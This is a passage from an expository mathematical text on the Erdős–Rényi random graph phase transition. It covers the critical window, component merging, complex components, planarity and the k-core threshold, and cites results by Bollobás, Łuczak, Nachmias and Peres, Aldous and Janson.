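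Erdős and Rényi's statement for N ~ n/2, where N is the number of edges and n the number of vertices, covers graphs whose largest components differ greatly in size. It applies when N exceeds n/2 by n^(5/6), since the ratio of N to n/2 then tends to one. The surplus is 2 per cent of n/2 for 10^12 vertices and 0.2 per cent for 10^18. With 10^12 vertices, their statement gives a largest component of the order of 100 million vertices, while Bollobás's theorem gives about 40 billion. With a deficit of the same size, which the statement also covers, his estimate is only some tens of thousands.

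The problem is visible in the tree formula. At c = 1 + ε, the expected number of trees with k vertices is roughly its value at c = 1 times the factor α^k from the previous section, which is about e^(−ε²k/2). If ε tends to zero, this factor is close to one for small trees. But for a tree of 100 million vertices and ε = 0.02, it is e^(−20,000), and no such tree will exist. Their estimate holds only if the factor stays near one at k = n^(2/3), so ε must shrink quickly enough as n grows.

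### Planarity

A graph is planar if you can draw it on a flat sheet without edges crossing. Erdős and Rényi correctly stated that a random graph is almost always planar for c below one and almost never for c above one. They also claimed that the change happens within a range of about √n edges around n/2, and that the graph is almost certainly not planar if the number of edges exceeds n/2 by any multiple of √n that grows without limit.

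Erdős and Rényi looked for long cycles with diagonals, which are edges joining two vertices of the cycle that are not neighbours on it. A cycle of k vertices has about k²/2 possible diagonals, each present with probability about 1/n, so diagonals become likely once k is comparable with √n. They computed the expected number of such cycles and wrote that the method they had used for isolated trees would complete the proof. The argument probably fails at this step, because isolated trees never share vertices, while cycles within one component can overlap heavily. A few unusual graphs with very many cycles can therefore account for most of the expected number.

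Erdős and Rényi could not calculate the probability that a random graph with about n/2 edges is planar. They showed only that the probability of a non-planar graph stays above some positive number, and added that it might even be 1, "though this seems unlikely". *The Birth of the Giant Component*, by Janson, Knuth and colleagues, later confirmed their doubt by putting the limiting probability that the graph is planar between 0.987 and 0.9998. Non-planar graphs are unlikely because a non-planar component must have complexity of at least 4, as Spencer notes, and components that complex are rare at n/2 edges.

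The error is clear, but the titles of later papers don't establish who corrected it. One candidate is a 1989 paper by Tomasz Łuczak and John Wierman, but its title, *The chromatic number of random graphs at the double-jump threshold*, suggests that it addresses a different question, which is how many colours the vertices need if no edge may join two of the same colour. Erdős and Rényi had shown that a graph with about n/2 edges almost surely needs at least three colours. *The Phase Transition in the Erdős-Rényi Random Graph Process*, a later survey, also cites a 1994 paper by Łuczak, Boris Pittel and Wierman on the structure of the graph at the transition, which is closer to the subject.

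Spencer places the loss of planarity inside the critical window, where the number of edges differs from n/2 by an amount of order n^(2/3). For 10^12 vertices, that is on the order of 100 million edges, whereas √n would give one million.

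## Why is the critical window n^(-1/3) wide?

In the critical window, two graphs built by the same rule can have largest components of very different sizes. When the average degree is 1 + ε, a search through the graph on average adds vertices to its queue slightly faster than it removes them, but the queue's length also varies at random. The upward trend outweighs the random variation only if ε is much larger than n^(-1/3), which sets the width of the window.

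### One width on three scales

Papers on the subject give the width as n^(-1/3), n^(-4/3) or n^(2/3). These are the same width, measured in average degree, in the edge probability p and in the number of edges. The position inside the window is λ, defined by

c = 1 + λ n^(-1/3).

Dividing by n gives p = 1/n + λ n^(-4/3), the form that Spencer uses. Each edge raises the average degree by 2/n, so the number of edges is about

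n/2 + (λ/2) n^(2/3).

In G(n, p) the number of edges is random, with a standard deviation of about √(n/2). For a million vertices that is about 700 edges, while one unit of λ is 5,000 edges, so the window is in the same place whether the number of edges is random or fixed. This would not hold for a window only √n edges wide, the width that Erdős and Rényi assumed for the loss of planarity, because the random variation in the number of edges would be about as large as the window.

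The window has no sharp ends, because the theorems hold for every fixed λ. The table covers λ from −4 to 4, the range over which Spencer follows a computer simulation with 100,000 vertices.

| Vertices n | One unit of λ in average degree | One unit of λ in edges | Share of the n/2 edges | Average degree for λ from −4 to 4 | Edges in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0215 | 1,077 | 2.15 per cent | 0.914 to 1.086 | about 8,600 |
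| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 per cent | 0.96 to 1.04 | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 500,000 | 0.1 per cent | 0.996 to 1.004 | 4,000,000 |

When the number of vertices grows from a million to a billion, the window becomes a hundred times wider in edges but ten times narrower in average degree. As n goes to infinity, the window in average degree shrinks to the single point c = 1. Spencer's run with a million vertices went from λ = −20 at 400,000 edges to λ = 20 at 600,000, so the whole window fell between the two readings.

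### Approaching from above

At average degree 1 + ε, the giant component has about 2εn vertices, and the largest of the others has a size of order 1/ε², times a logarithm. As ε shrinks, the giant gets smaller and its nearest rival gets larger. Leaving out the logarithm, they meet when

2εn = 1/ε², or ε³ = 1/(2n).

So ε is of order n^(-1/3) at the meeting point, and both components are of order n^(2/3).

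The logarithm doesn't change the n^(-1/3) scaling because it is the logarithm of nε³, which is of constant order where the two sizes meet. If it were ln n, they would meet at an ε larger by a factor of about (ln n)^(1/3), which is 2.4 for a million vertices.

The table below gives the figures for a billion vertices. The last column, calculated from Erdős and Rényi's formula for the expected number of trees, gives the size that, on average, one tree outside the giant component reaches.

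| Average degree | 1/ε² | Giant component, by the survival equation | Largest other tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 | 176 million | about 1,400 |
| 1.01 | 10,000 | 19.7 million | about 45,000 |
| 1.001 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 million | about 300,000 |

The giant component is more than 100,000 times as large as the second-largest component at c = 1.1, about 440 times at 1.01 and only about seven times at 1.001. The last row is at λ = 1, inside the window, where neither formula is reliable.

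Component sizes also become random at ε = n^(-1/3). The number of components that reach a size of order 1/ε² is of order nε³. When there are thousands of them, random differences between graphs largely average out. At ε = n^(-1/3) there are only a handful, so the outcome depends on each one.

### Starting at the critical point

The exponent also follows from the graph at exactly c = 1. There the branching process has at least k members with probability about 0.8/√k, so we expect about 0.8n/√k vertices in components of size k or more. Any such component contains at least k vertices, so one is unlikely to exist when k is much larger than 0.8n/√k. This happens when k^(3/2) is much larger than n, that is, when k is much larger than n^(2/3).

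Spencer considers components with at least k = K n^(2/3) vertices. The expected number of vertices in such components is 0.8 n^(2/3)/√K, and each component contains at least K n^(2/3), so the probability that one exists is at most the ratio of these numbers, 0.8/K^(3/2). This bound is 2.5 per cent for K = 10 and 0.08 per cent for K = 100. The branching process ignores the fact that the search uses up vertices, so the true expectation is somewhat smaller. For small K, many such components are expected. In a graph of a billion vertices with K = 0.01, the tree formula gives about 270 components of at least 10,000 vertices. A proof must also show that the actual number rarely falls far below this expected number.

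The width of the window follows from the size of the largest components at average degree 1, which is about n^(2/3) vertices. Moving the average degree from 1 to 1 + ε multiplies the expected number of trees with k vertices by roughly e^(−ε²k/2). If ε = λn^(−1/3) and k = n^(2/3), this factor is e^(−λ²/2). The number of trees of that size therefore stays similar to the number at average degree 1 while λ is moderate, but the graph has almost none once λ is far from 0 in either direction.

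The width also follows from counting pairs. Two components of size n^(2/3) have n^(4/3) pairs of vertices between them, out of about n²/2 in the whole graph. A new edge therefore joins them with probability 2n^(-2/3), and after n^(2/3)/2 edges, which is one unit of λ, the expected number of edges between them reaches one.

### The mean component size

The component containing a randomly chosen vertex has a mean size of about 1/ε just below the threshold. Above it, the vertex lies in the giant component with probability 2ε, and the giant has 2εn vertices, so the mean is about 4ε²n. These are equal when ε³ = 1/(4n), which again makes ε of order n^(-1/3). The mean component size at that ε is of order n^(1/3), which is in the hundreds for a million vertices.

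Some mathematicians define the threshold of other finite graphs as the p at which the mean component size equals this value, n^(1/3). That definition already contains the exponent 1/3. Nachmias and Peres proposed one that does not, which places the threshold where one more edge has the greatest relative effect on the mean component size. Janson and Warnke tested it in *On the critical probability in percolation* (2016).

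Below the threshold, the mean grows at a relative rate of 1/ε as the average degree rises, so at c = 0.9 an increase of 0.001 in c adds about 1 per cent to it. Above the threshold the rate is 2/ε, so at c = 1.1 the same increase adds about 2 per cent. The rate therefore rises as c approaches the threshold from either side, and must peak somewhere in between. Janson and Warnke proved that the peak lies inside the critical window and that its height, measured per unit of p, is of order n^(4/3). The width of the window in p is the reciprocal of this height, n^(-4/3).

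They also proved that the peak is not at λ = 0. Their numerical work puts it near λ = 1, which for a million vertices means about 505,000 edges rather than 500,000. The point c = 1 has no special status within the window, which narrows to that point as n grows.

### From Bollobás to Łuczak

Erdős and Rényi stated that the largest component at c = 1 has order n^(2/3), but they proved only the lower bound, by counting trees. Nachmias and Peres (2008) point out the missing upper bound in *The critical random graph, with martingales*. Proving it by counting also requires dealing with components that contain cycles, and the proof came only with the work of Bollobás and Łuczak.

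Bollobás proved in 1984 that once the graph has n/2 + √(ln n) · n^(2/3) edges, it has exactly one component with at least n^(2/3) vertices, while each of the others has fewer than half that number. His proof uses bounds on the number of connected graphs with a given number of vertices and edges to show that, with high probability, from slightly before this moment no component ever has a size between n^(2/3)/2 and n^(2/3). Two components below this gap have fewer than n^(2/3) vertices in total, so if they merge, the result is also below the gap. No new large component can therefore form, and the existing ones can only absorb small ones or merge with one another.

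To merge the large components, Bollobás divided their vertices into blocks of at least n^(2/3) and added about n^(2/3)/2 more edges. Any two blocks then have an edge between them with probability above one half. Since the number of blocks grows with n, the new edges almost certainly connect all the blocks.

The factor √(ln n) is an artifact of the proof. Bollobás's starting point corresponds to λ = 2√(ln n), which is 7.4 for a million vertices and 9.1 for a billion, and keeps rising with n. His theorem therefore left a gap between the window, where λ stays fixed, and the region it covered. Tomasz Łuczak closed the gap in 1990 by proving the result whenever λ tends to infinity, however slowly. Bollobás and Riordan trace the difficulty of both original proofs to the components with cycles, which their own 2012 proof avoids counting.

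Their proof also shows why the argument for a single giant stops working at the window. It sprinkles edges with probability n^(-4/3) to merge the large components, which raises λ by 1. When λ is large, this hardly changes the graph. Inside the window, it changes the graph appreciably, so the sprinkled edges can't be treated as a small correction.

### Nachmias and Peres's proof

Nachmias and Peres prove the n^(2/3) bound at c = 1 in a few pages, without counting graphs. They follow the queue of vertices found but not yet examined. Each step removes one vertex from the queue and adds its new neighbours. At c = 1 a vertex has at most one new neighbour on average, so the expected length of the queue does not rise.

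The proof compares the queue with a process S that starts at 1 and is never shorter than the queue. In S, every vertex has the full n candidates for neighbours. Each step changes S by zero on average, which makes S a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. By the optional stopping theorem, a player cannot change the expected result of a fair game by choosing when to stop, provided the amounts at stake stay bounded.

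The easy form of the bound then takes four steps.

1. Stop when S either falls to 0 or reaches a height H. The expected value at that moment is still 1, so S reaches H with probability at most 1/H.
2. The square of S grows by about 1 per step on average, so S² minus the number of steps is also practically a fair game. When play stops, S² averages at most H + 3, which means that the expected number of steps is also at most H + 3. Play therefore lasts H² steps or more with probability at most 2/H.
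3. If a component has more than H² vertices, then either S reached H or play lasted at least H² steps. The probability is at most 3/H. For a component of more than k vertices this gives 3/√k, which is the same power of k as in the branching process, with 3 in place of 0.8.
4. The count that Spencer uses then shows that the largest component exceeds A n^(2/3) with probability at most 6/A^(3/2).

For A = 10 this bound is 19 per cent, which is far too high because S assumes an unlimited supply of vertices. The real search has used up at least t vertices after t steps, so a vertex then has at most 1 − t/n new neighbours on average. Over t steps, these losses shorten the queue by about t²/(2n), while the random variation in its length is about √t. The two are of similar size when t^(3/2) is of order n, so t is again of order n^(2/3).

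The same comparison explains how rare very large components are. For t = A n^(2/3), the loss is A² n^(1/3)/2 and the typical random variation is √A n^(1/3). To keep the queue from emptying, chance must supply a deviation of A^(3/2)/2 times the typical size. For a normal distribution, the probability of that is roughly e^(−A³/8). Nachmias and Peres prove a bound of this form, e^(−cA³) with a constant c that here does not stand for the average degree. In explicit terms, for A above 8 and more than 1,000 vertices, the probability is at most

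(4/A) e^(−A²(A − 4)/32).

With a billion vertices and A = 10, the largest component at c = 1 has more than 10 million vertices with probability below three in a billion.

In the other direction, Nachmias and Peres show that the queue usually climbs to a height of order n^(1/3) and then takes order n^(2/3) steps to empty. The resulting bound is much weaker. The probability that the largest component has fewer than δ n^(2/3) vertices is at most 15 δ^(3/5), so for a billion vertices the bound shows only that the largest component has at least 100 vertices with probability at least 94 per cent. Nachmias and Peres do not claim that their constants are the best possible. They wanted bounds that apply to a graph of a given size, not just in the limit.

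Away from c = 1, the trend of the queue is εt − t²/(2n), which peaks at ε²n/2 after εn steps. At the peak, the random variation is about √(εn). The ratio of the peak to the variation is

(ε²n/2) / √(εn) = λ^(3/2)/2,

so it depends on λ alone. With a million vertices and c = 1.01, where λ = 1, the trend would lift the queue to about 50 vertices, but chance moves it by about 100 either way. The queue may well empty long before the trend would bring it to zero, or last a good deal longer. At c = 1.1, where λ = 10, the trend lifts the queue to about 4,300 vertices and chance moves it by about 300. A search that gets through its first steps is then almost certain to carry on until it has found nearly the whole giant component.

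### On either side of the window

The window separates two regimes that the original statement in terms of fixed c leaves out. In both, the average degree tends to one as n grows, but so slowly that λ tends to plus or minus infinity. With ε for the distance of the average degree from one, the full sequence is:

| Regime | Average degree | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | fixed, below 1 | order log n | order log n |
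| Barely subcritical | 1 − ε, with ε → 0 and nε³ → ∞ | (2/ε²) ln(nε³) | the same, to leading order |
| Critical window | 1 + λ n^(-1/3), with λ fixed | a random multiple of n^(2/3) | a random multiple of n^(2/3) |
| Barely supercritical | 1 + ε, with ε → 0 and nε³ → ∞ | 2εn | (2/ε²) ln(nε³) |
| Supercritical | fixed, above 1 | y(c)·n | order log n |

In 2007 Nachmias and Peres also used martingales to prove the formulas for the barely subcritical and barely supercritical regimes. The formula for C1 above the window is Łuczak's sharpened version of Bollobás's theorem.

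In the barely subcritical regime, every component is a tree or has a single cycle. The leading components are nearly equal in size and much smaller than n^(2/3), but they grow as λ rises towards the window. In the barely supercritical regime, C1 is much larger than n^(2/3) and C2 is much smaller. C1 has high complexity, while every other component is still a tree or has one cycle. C1 is not yet a giant in the strict sense, because its share of the vertices, 2ε, tends to zero.

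In a graph with 10^12 vertices, n^(2/3) is 100 million, and average degrees of 0.999 and 1.001 correspond to λ = −10 and λ = 10. At 1.001, the largest component has about 2 billion vertices, 0.2 per cent of the graph. The asymptotic formula puts the second-largest at 14 million, and gives the same figure for the largest component at 0.999. The tree formula suggests only about 4.5 million in both cases. The asymptotic formula is correct in the limit, but it omits a term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm, and that term is still large for any graph that a computer could store. Bollobás's 1984 version includes a term of this kind.

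He also gave a quick account of how C1 grows above the window, where the rest of the graph is like one slightly below the threshold. Let L be the size of C1 after n/2 + s edges, so that ε = 2s/n. A new edge has one end in C1 with probability about 2L/n. Its other end lies in a small component with a mean size of 1/ε, or n/(2s), so the expected gain is

(2L/n) × (n/(2s)) = L/s.

Since L grows by L/s for each unit of s, it is proportional to s. The constant is 4, which matches the gain of four vertices per edge from the survival equation. With 10^12 vertices, L needs another 500 million edges to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion, as many as it would have needed to grow from zero to 2 billion at that rate.

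## How do the components merge inside the window?

Inside the critical window, two components merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, so the largest components are the most likely to join one another. By the upper end of the window, they have usually combined into one, and the remaining components are much smaller.

### The merging rule

It helps to measure components in units of n^(2/3), so that a component of size a has a·n^(2/3) vertices. Between two components of sizes a and b there are ab·n^(4/3) pairs of vertices. When λ rises by a small amount dλ, the edge probability p rises by n^(-4/3) dλ, and each pair gains an edge with that probability. The chance that the two components join is therefore

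ab·n^(4/3) × n^(-4/3) dλ = ab dλ.

Two components of n^(2/3) vertices have n^(4/3) pairs of vertices between them, and the window in p has width n^(-4/3), so the n's cancel and the rule is the same for a hundred thousand vertices as for a billion. With size measured in units of n^(2/3) vertices, two components of size 1 join with a probability of about 10 per cent while λ rises by 0.1, and two components of size 0.1 join with a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

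Two components merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, a process mathematicians call the multiplicative coalescent. Spencer compares it to gravity, which also depends on the product of two masses, although distance plays no part in the merging of components.

A component of size a joins one of size b at rate ab and gains b when it does. Its average growth per unit of λ is therefore

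a × (sum of b² over all the other components).

Two components merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, so a component twice as large as another gains about twice as many vertices from the same surroundings. In percentage terms the two grow equally fast, so this alone would not make one component dominate. One comes to dominate because the product is highest for the two largest components. The second-largest is therefore the one most likely to merge with the largest, and when it does, a much smaller component takes second place.

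The sum of b² is the mean size of the component containing a random vertex, divided by n^(1/3). Inside the window that mean is of order n^(1/3), so the sum stays finite as n grows. The sum of the sizes b grows without limit, because all n vertices together make n^(1/3) units of n^(2/3) vertices each. That is 46 units for 100,000 vertices and 1,000 for a billion. Most vertices lie in components too small to have much effect on the growth of the large ones.

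### A run with 100,000 vertices

Spencer simulated this stage on a graph with 100,000 vertices, adding one random edge at a time and recording the sizes of the ten largest components at every whole value of λ from −4 to 4. He gives the sizes in units of n^(2/3), which is 2,154 vertices here; the table lists them in vertices.

| λ | Edges | Largest component | Second-largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 45,700 | 300 | 220 |
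| −3 | 46,800 | 390 | 340 |
| −2 | 47,800 | 520 | 410 |
| −1 | 48,900 | 600 | 560 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 800 | 780 |
| 1 | 51,100 | 1,770 | 840 |
| 2 | 52,200 | 2,500 | 1,850 |
| 3 | 53,200 | 9,070 | 470 |
| 4 | 54,300 | 12,670 | 520 |

At λ = 0 the two largest components differed in size by only about 20 vertices. Over the next 1,080 edges the largest merged with the third-largest and the fifth-largest, while the second-largest gained only about 60 vertices. The second-largest had been almost exactly as likely to merge with the third-largest, so the largest pulled ahead by chance.

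At λ = 2 the gap had narrowed again, with 2,500 vertices in the largest component and 1,850 in the second-largest. Within the next 1,080 edges, the five largest components merged. Together they had about 7,090 vertices, and smaller components added nearly 2,000 more, for a total of 9,070. The new second-largest component, with 470 vertices, had been the sixth-largest at λ = 2.

Such a collapse is not unusual under the merging rule. At λ = 2 the two largest components had sizes 1.16 and 0.86, whose product is almost exactly 1. Increasing λ by one therefore adds about one direct edge between them on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Among all five components the expected number is about four, the fewest that can connect them. About four of the 1,080 edges accounted for most of the collapse, and the rest joined small components or fell inside existing ones.

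The component that ended up largest was not the largest at the start. At λ = −4 the largest had 300 vertices, but by λ = −3 two components of about 150 vertices each had merged, picked up some smaller ones and overtaken it. Between λ = −2 and λ = −1 the largest component grew from 520 vertices to 560, but one with 280 merged with one with 130 and, after further small gains, overtook it at 600. The new component remained the largest at every later reading.

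The merging rule explains why the largest component is often overtaken below the window. There the mean component size is about 1/ε, so the sum of b² is about 1/|λ|, and any given component grows on average in proportion to 1/|λ|. The largest size, however, grows roughly like 1/λ². If |λ| falls by a factor of k, the largest size grows by a factor of nearly k², but the component that was largest before grows only k-fold on average. For large k, some other component has almost certainly overtaken it.

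Far above the window, the largest component has size about 2λ and the others have size of order 1/λ², up to a logarithmic factor, so merging two of the others cannot produce a larger one. The last change in which component is largest must therefore happen earlier, and Spencer credits Tomasz Łuczak with the theorem that it happens inside the critical window.

### Component sizes as stretches of a random path

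One run shows one possible outcome but not its probability. David Aldous found the probabilities in 1997 by showing that the component sizes inside the window have the same distribution as certain lengths along a random curve. The curve comes from the search queue described earlier.

The search goes through the entire graph, starting again from an unvisited vertex whenever it finishes a component. Each step adds the number of newly found neighbours minus one to a running total that never resets. Each time the search completes a component, the total falls to a new low, one below the last. The size of a component is therefore the number of steps between one new low and the next.

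Like the queue, the total has a trend of about εt − t²/(2n) after t steps and a random variation of about √t. Now let t = s·n^(2/3) and ε = λn^(-1/3). The trend becomes n^(1/3)(λs − s²/2) and the variation n^(1/3)√s. Dividing both by n^(1/3) removes n altogether, and as n grows the path approaches

W(s) = B(s) + λs − s²/2,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a walk with many small, independent random steps. The other two terms are the parabolic drift. An excursion is a stretch during which the curve stays above its previous minimum. Aldous's theorem says that the sizes of C1, C2, C3 and so on, each divided by n^(2/3), converge jointly to the lengths of the excursions, listed from longest to shortest.

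The drift has slope λ − s. At λ = −4 the curve falls steeply from the start, so it keeps setting new lows and every excursion is short. At λ = 0 it starts level and then bends down, and the lengths of the early excursions depend on chance. At λ = 3 the drift rises until s = 3 and returns to its starting level at s = 6, so the curve typically has one long excursion of length about 6, followed by short ones.

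In Spencer's run, the largest component at λ = 3 had size 4.21 instead of 6. Part of the difference comes from the finite size of the graph, because with 100,000 vertices the equation for the giant fraction gives about 11,900 vertices, or 5.5 units. The rest is due to chance. Near s = 6 the curve has a standard deviation of about √6, or 2.4, and its trend falls at a rate of 3, so the end of the excursion has a standard deviation of about 0.8. The component was therefore about 1.6 standard deviations smaller than the expected 5.5.

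The statement that C1 is of order n^(2/3) allows the largest component to have half of n^(2/3) vertices or ten times n^(2/3), and gives no relation between C1 and C2. Aldous's theorem gives, for each λ, the limiting probability that C1 is at least twice as large as C2, or that a given number of components exceed a given size. It also shows that Spencer's figures carry over to larger graphs. With a billion vertices, components of 1.16 million and 860,000 vertices at λ = 2 are about as likely as the corresponding pair in his run. They would contain only 0.12 and 0.09 per cent of the vertices, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 per cent in his run.

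The theorem also covers the whole merging process. Bhamidi, Broutin and colleagues describe the standard multiplicative coalescent in *Scaling limits of random graph models at criticality* (2014). It is defined for all λ from minus to plus infinity, so it has no starting time. At each λ, the component sizes have the distribution of the excursion lengths, and they change by the merging rule as λ increases. As λ goes to minus infinity, all the component sizes shrink to zero.

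### How far apart the vertices are

The same curve roughly gives the distances within the largest components. During an excursion, the queue is about n^(1/3) vertices long. In a breadth-first search, the queue holds roughly one generation of the family tree, so a component of n^(2/3) vertices has about n^(2/3)/n^(1/3) = n^(1/3) generations. The distance between two vertices in one of the largest components is therefore typically of order n^(1/3), which is about 46 in a graph with 100,000 vertices and 1,000 in a graph with a billion.

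When distances are divided by n^(1/3), the large components converge to random fractals as n grows. Bhamidi and colleagues describe each fractal as a continuous random tree with a finite number of shortcuts.

A component of n^(2/3) vertices inside the window forms from smaller components, here called blobs, that existed shortly before the window, at average degree 1 − n^(-δ) with δ below 1/3. The blob around a random vertex has about n^δ vertices, so the larger component consists of about n^(2/3−δ) blobs. A route through it passes through about n^(1/3−δ) blobs and takes about n^δ steps in each, for a total of about n^(1/3) steps. Routes run mainly through the larger blobs because links attach to blobs in proportion to their size. Distances in a random tree grow like the square root of its size, and applying that rule both within and between blobs gives the same total but wrongly predicts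 about n^(1/3−δ/2) blobs with n^(δ/2) steps in each. With a billion vertices and δ = 0.2, a route passes through about 16 blobs with 63 steps in each, whereas the square-root rule predicts 126 blobs with 8 steps in each.

### Cycles

When two components merge, their complexities add up, so two trees make a tree. New cycles come only from edges within a component. A component with an^(2/3) vertices has about a²n^(4/3)/2 pairs of vertices, so, as Spencer notes, its complexity rises by one at rate a²/2 per unit of λ. At a = 1, a component gains about one cycle per two units of λ. At a = 5.88, the size of the largest component at the end of Spencer's run, it gains about 17 per unit, or about one for every 60 edges added to the graph.

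Above the window, the largest component has size about 2λ, so its complexity grows at a rate of about 2λ² and reaches roughly (2/3)λ³. The search curve gives the same result. An edge from the vertex being examined to any vertex already in the queue closes a cycle, and each such edge is present with probability about 1/n, so the expected number of extra edges over the whole search is the area under the excursion. For the trend alone, that area is (2/3)λ³, or 18 at λ = 3.

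Janson and colleagues calculated the exact limits. They call a component complex if it has more edges than vertices, which means a complexity of at least 2. The excess of a graph is the sum, over its complex components, of complexity minus one. A graph whose components are all trees or have a single cycle has an excess of 0.

| λ | Chance that there is no complex component | Chance that the excess is at most 2 | Mean excess |
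|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 per cent | 96.9 per cent | 0.3 |
| 1 | 47.5 per cent | 76.9 per cent | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.0 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 19.0 |

At λ = −2, a graph still has a 98.3 per cent chance of having no complex component. So almost every graph acquires its first complex component within the window, and after λ rises by another unit or two, it has a dozen or more extra cycles.

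Simulations of 1,000 graphs, each with 20,000 vertices, allowed repeated edges and edges from a vertex to itself, which simplify the theory. The first cycle appeared after 6,769 edges on average, at an average degree of about 0.68. The first complex component came much later, after 10,331 edges (λ ≈ 0.9), and had 1,442 vertices on average. Reaching an excess of 2 took another 170 edges, but the step from 9 to 10 took only 35. By then the complex part had about 3,400 vertices, or 17 per cent of the graph. These events all came slightly later than the limiting formulas predict for graphs of this size.

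### Is there ever more than one complex component?

In 1988, students in a class taught by the computer scientist Richard Karp simulated growing random graphs. Janson and colleagues began their research after a rumour spread that none of these graphs had ever contained two complex components at once. If this were always true, the first component to become complex would be certain to grow into the giant, and the theory would be much simpler.

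The rumour was false. The students had examined their graphs only at n/2 edges and a few other fixed moments. At n/2 edges, the probability of at most one complex component is 0.9957. But a second one sometimes appears a little later and soon merges with the first, so snapshots miss it. Over the evolution of the graph, the probability that two complex components never coexist tends to 5π/18, or about 0.873. Spencer's article gives this number as the probability that two do coexist at some point, but that probability is only about 0.127.

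The number comes from a chain of steps. Suppose that there is one complex component and that the excess is r. The excess rises when a new edge falls between two vertices in components that have cycles. If at least one end is in the complex component, there is still only one. If both ends are in components with a single cycle, a second complex component forms. The probability of this is

5 / ((6r + 1)(6r + 5)),

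which is 6.5 per cent for r = 1, 2.3 per cent for r = 2 and 1.1 per cent for r = 3. The danger passes quickly, because the complex component grows and absorbs the components with single cycles. Multiplying the probabilities of avoiding a second complex component at every step gives 5π/18. In the simulations, 897 of the 1,000 graphs never had two, somewhat more than the limit suggests, and the theory does put the probability above 5π/18 for small n.

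### Why the graph stops being planar here

A graph is non-planar if it contains either of two patterns, in which paths may replace single edges. The first has five vertices, each joined to all the others. The second has two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to all three in the other group. Inside the window, only the second pattern matters.

Removing all the branches of a complex component that do not lie on a cycle or on a path between cycles leaves a network of junctions connected by long paths. Janson and colleagues show that, with high probability, exactly three paths meet at each junction, so a component with excess r has 2r junctions and 3r paths. Since the paths are typically about n^(1/3) edges long, two junctions coincide only with a probability of order n^(-1/3). The pattern with five vertices needs five junctions where four paths meet, so its probability at n/2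 edges is of order n^(-5/3). The pattern with two groups of three needs six junctions with three paths each, as in an ordinary component with excess 3.

A graph with an excess of 2 or less is therefore planar, so the third column of the table gives a lower bound on the probability of planarity. This bound falls from 97 per cent at λ = 0 to 1.4 per cent at λ = 3. A graph with a larger excess can still be planar if its paths are arranged to avoid the pattern. Such arrangements become rare as the number of junctions grows, but for any λ inside the window, both planar and non-planar graphs still occur with positive probability.

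## Is the double jump a discontinuity?

The double jump is a discontinuity in the power of n that describes the size of the largest component. But the share of vertices in that component rises continuously from zero, so it is close to zero just above the threshold.

Physicists classify a transition by how the quantity that marks it, called the order parameter, changes. Here that quantity is the giant fraction y(c). The order parameter rises gradually from zero in a continuous, or second-order, transition and jumps from zero to a positive value in a discontinuous, or first-order, one. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) state in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* that the Erdős–Rényi transition is continuous. Only the slope of y(c) jumps at c = 1, from 0 below the threshold to 2 just above it.

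### The gaps between the exponents

The exponent of n in the size of C1 jumps from 0 to 2/3 to 1 only because c stays fixed while n grows. If the distance from the threshold instead shrinks as ε = n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1/3, then by the formulas for the two sides of the critical window, C1 has about n^(2a) vertices below the threshold, up to a logarithmic factor, and about 2n^(1−a) above it. With a = 1/6, for example, the exponents are 1/3 and 5/6. As a increases from 0 to 1/3, the exponent rises continuously from 0 to 2/3 below the threshold and falls continuously from 1 to 2/3 above it.

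There is no gap in a graph of a given size. In Spencer's run with 100,000 vertices, the exponent, measured as ln|C1| / ln n, was 0.50 at λ = −4, 0.58 at λ = 0 and 0.82 at λ = 4. As n grows, the distribution of |C1| / n^(2/3) approaches the limit that Aldous found, which changes smoothly with λ.

In a single run, the largest component still grows in steps, because one edge can join two large components. The components that merge inside the critical window have on the order of n^(2/3) vertices, so one edge can add a fraction of order n^(−1/3) of all vertices to the largest component. The value of n^(−1/3) is about 2 per cent for a graph of 100,000 vertices and 0.1 per cent for a billion.

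### Every bar has its own threshold

An observer who only asks whether some component holds at least a share δ of the vertices gets a yes or a no. Putting y = δ in the survival equation gives the average degree at which the answer changes:

c = −ln(1 − δ) / δ.

For any fixed δ this is a sharp threshold. As n grows, the probability of "yes" tends to 0 for every c below the threshold and to 1 for every c above it.

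| Bar δ | Threshold c | Edges, for a million vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.005 | 502,500 |
| 10 per cent | 1.054 | 526,800 |
| 50 per cent | 1.386 | 693,100 |
| 90 per cent | 2.558 | 1,279,200 |
| 99 per cent | 4.652 | 2,325,800 |

An observer with a bar of one half would date the emergence of the giant at 693,000 edges, long after it had begun to grow, and one with a bar of 90 per cent at nearly 1.3 million. Both would see an abrupt change. Ráth's formula for the random variation in the size of the giant, divided by the slope of y(c), gives the width of the change as a standard deviation in c of

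1 / √(δ(1 − δ)n).

In a graph with a million vertices, the probability that the giant component contains at least half of them rises from about 2 per cent at average degree c = 1.382 to about 98 per cent at c = 1.390. Over that range the giant component grows by less than one per cent of the vertices. The standard deviation of the transition, measured in c, is 0.002.

The sharpness has little to do with percolation, because any quantity that rises steadily and varies little from run to run will cross a fixed bar at a predictable moment, where the yes-or-no answer flips. The bar can even hide the real transition. With a million vertices, a bar of 1 per cent is 10,000 vertices, which is n^(2/3). The crossing then happens inside the critical window, at an average degree that differs from run to run, so the lowest bar in the table gives the least sharp answer for a graph of this size.

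### A core that arrives at full size

Some properties of the same random graph do change discontinuously. The k-core of a graph is its largest subgraph in which every vertex has at least k neighbours within it. Repeatedly deleting vertices with fewer than k remaining neighbours, until there are no such vertices, leaves the k-core.

Pittel, Spencer and Wormald, in *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph*, give a heuristic based on the branching process. Let x be the probability that a vertex at the end of an edge survives the deletions. It already has the neighbour at the other end, so it needs at least k − 1 surviving children. The number of surviving children is Poisson with mean cx. For k = 2 the condition is

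x = 1 − e^(−cx),

the survival equation again, whose solution grows from zero at c = 1. For k = 3 it is

x = 1 − e^(−cx)(1 + cx).

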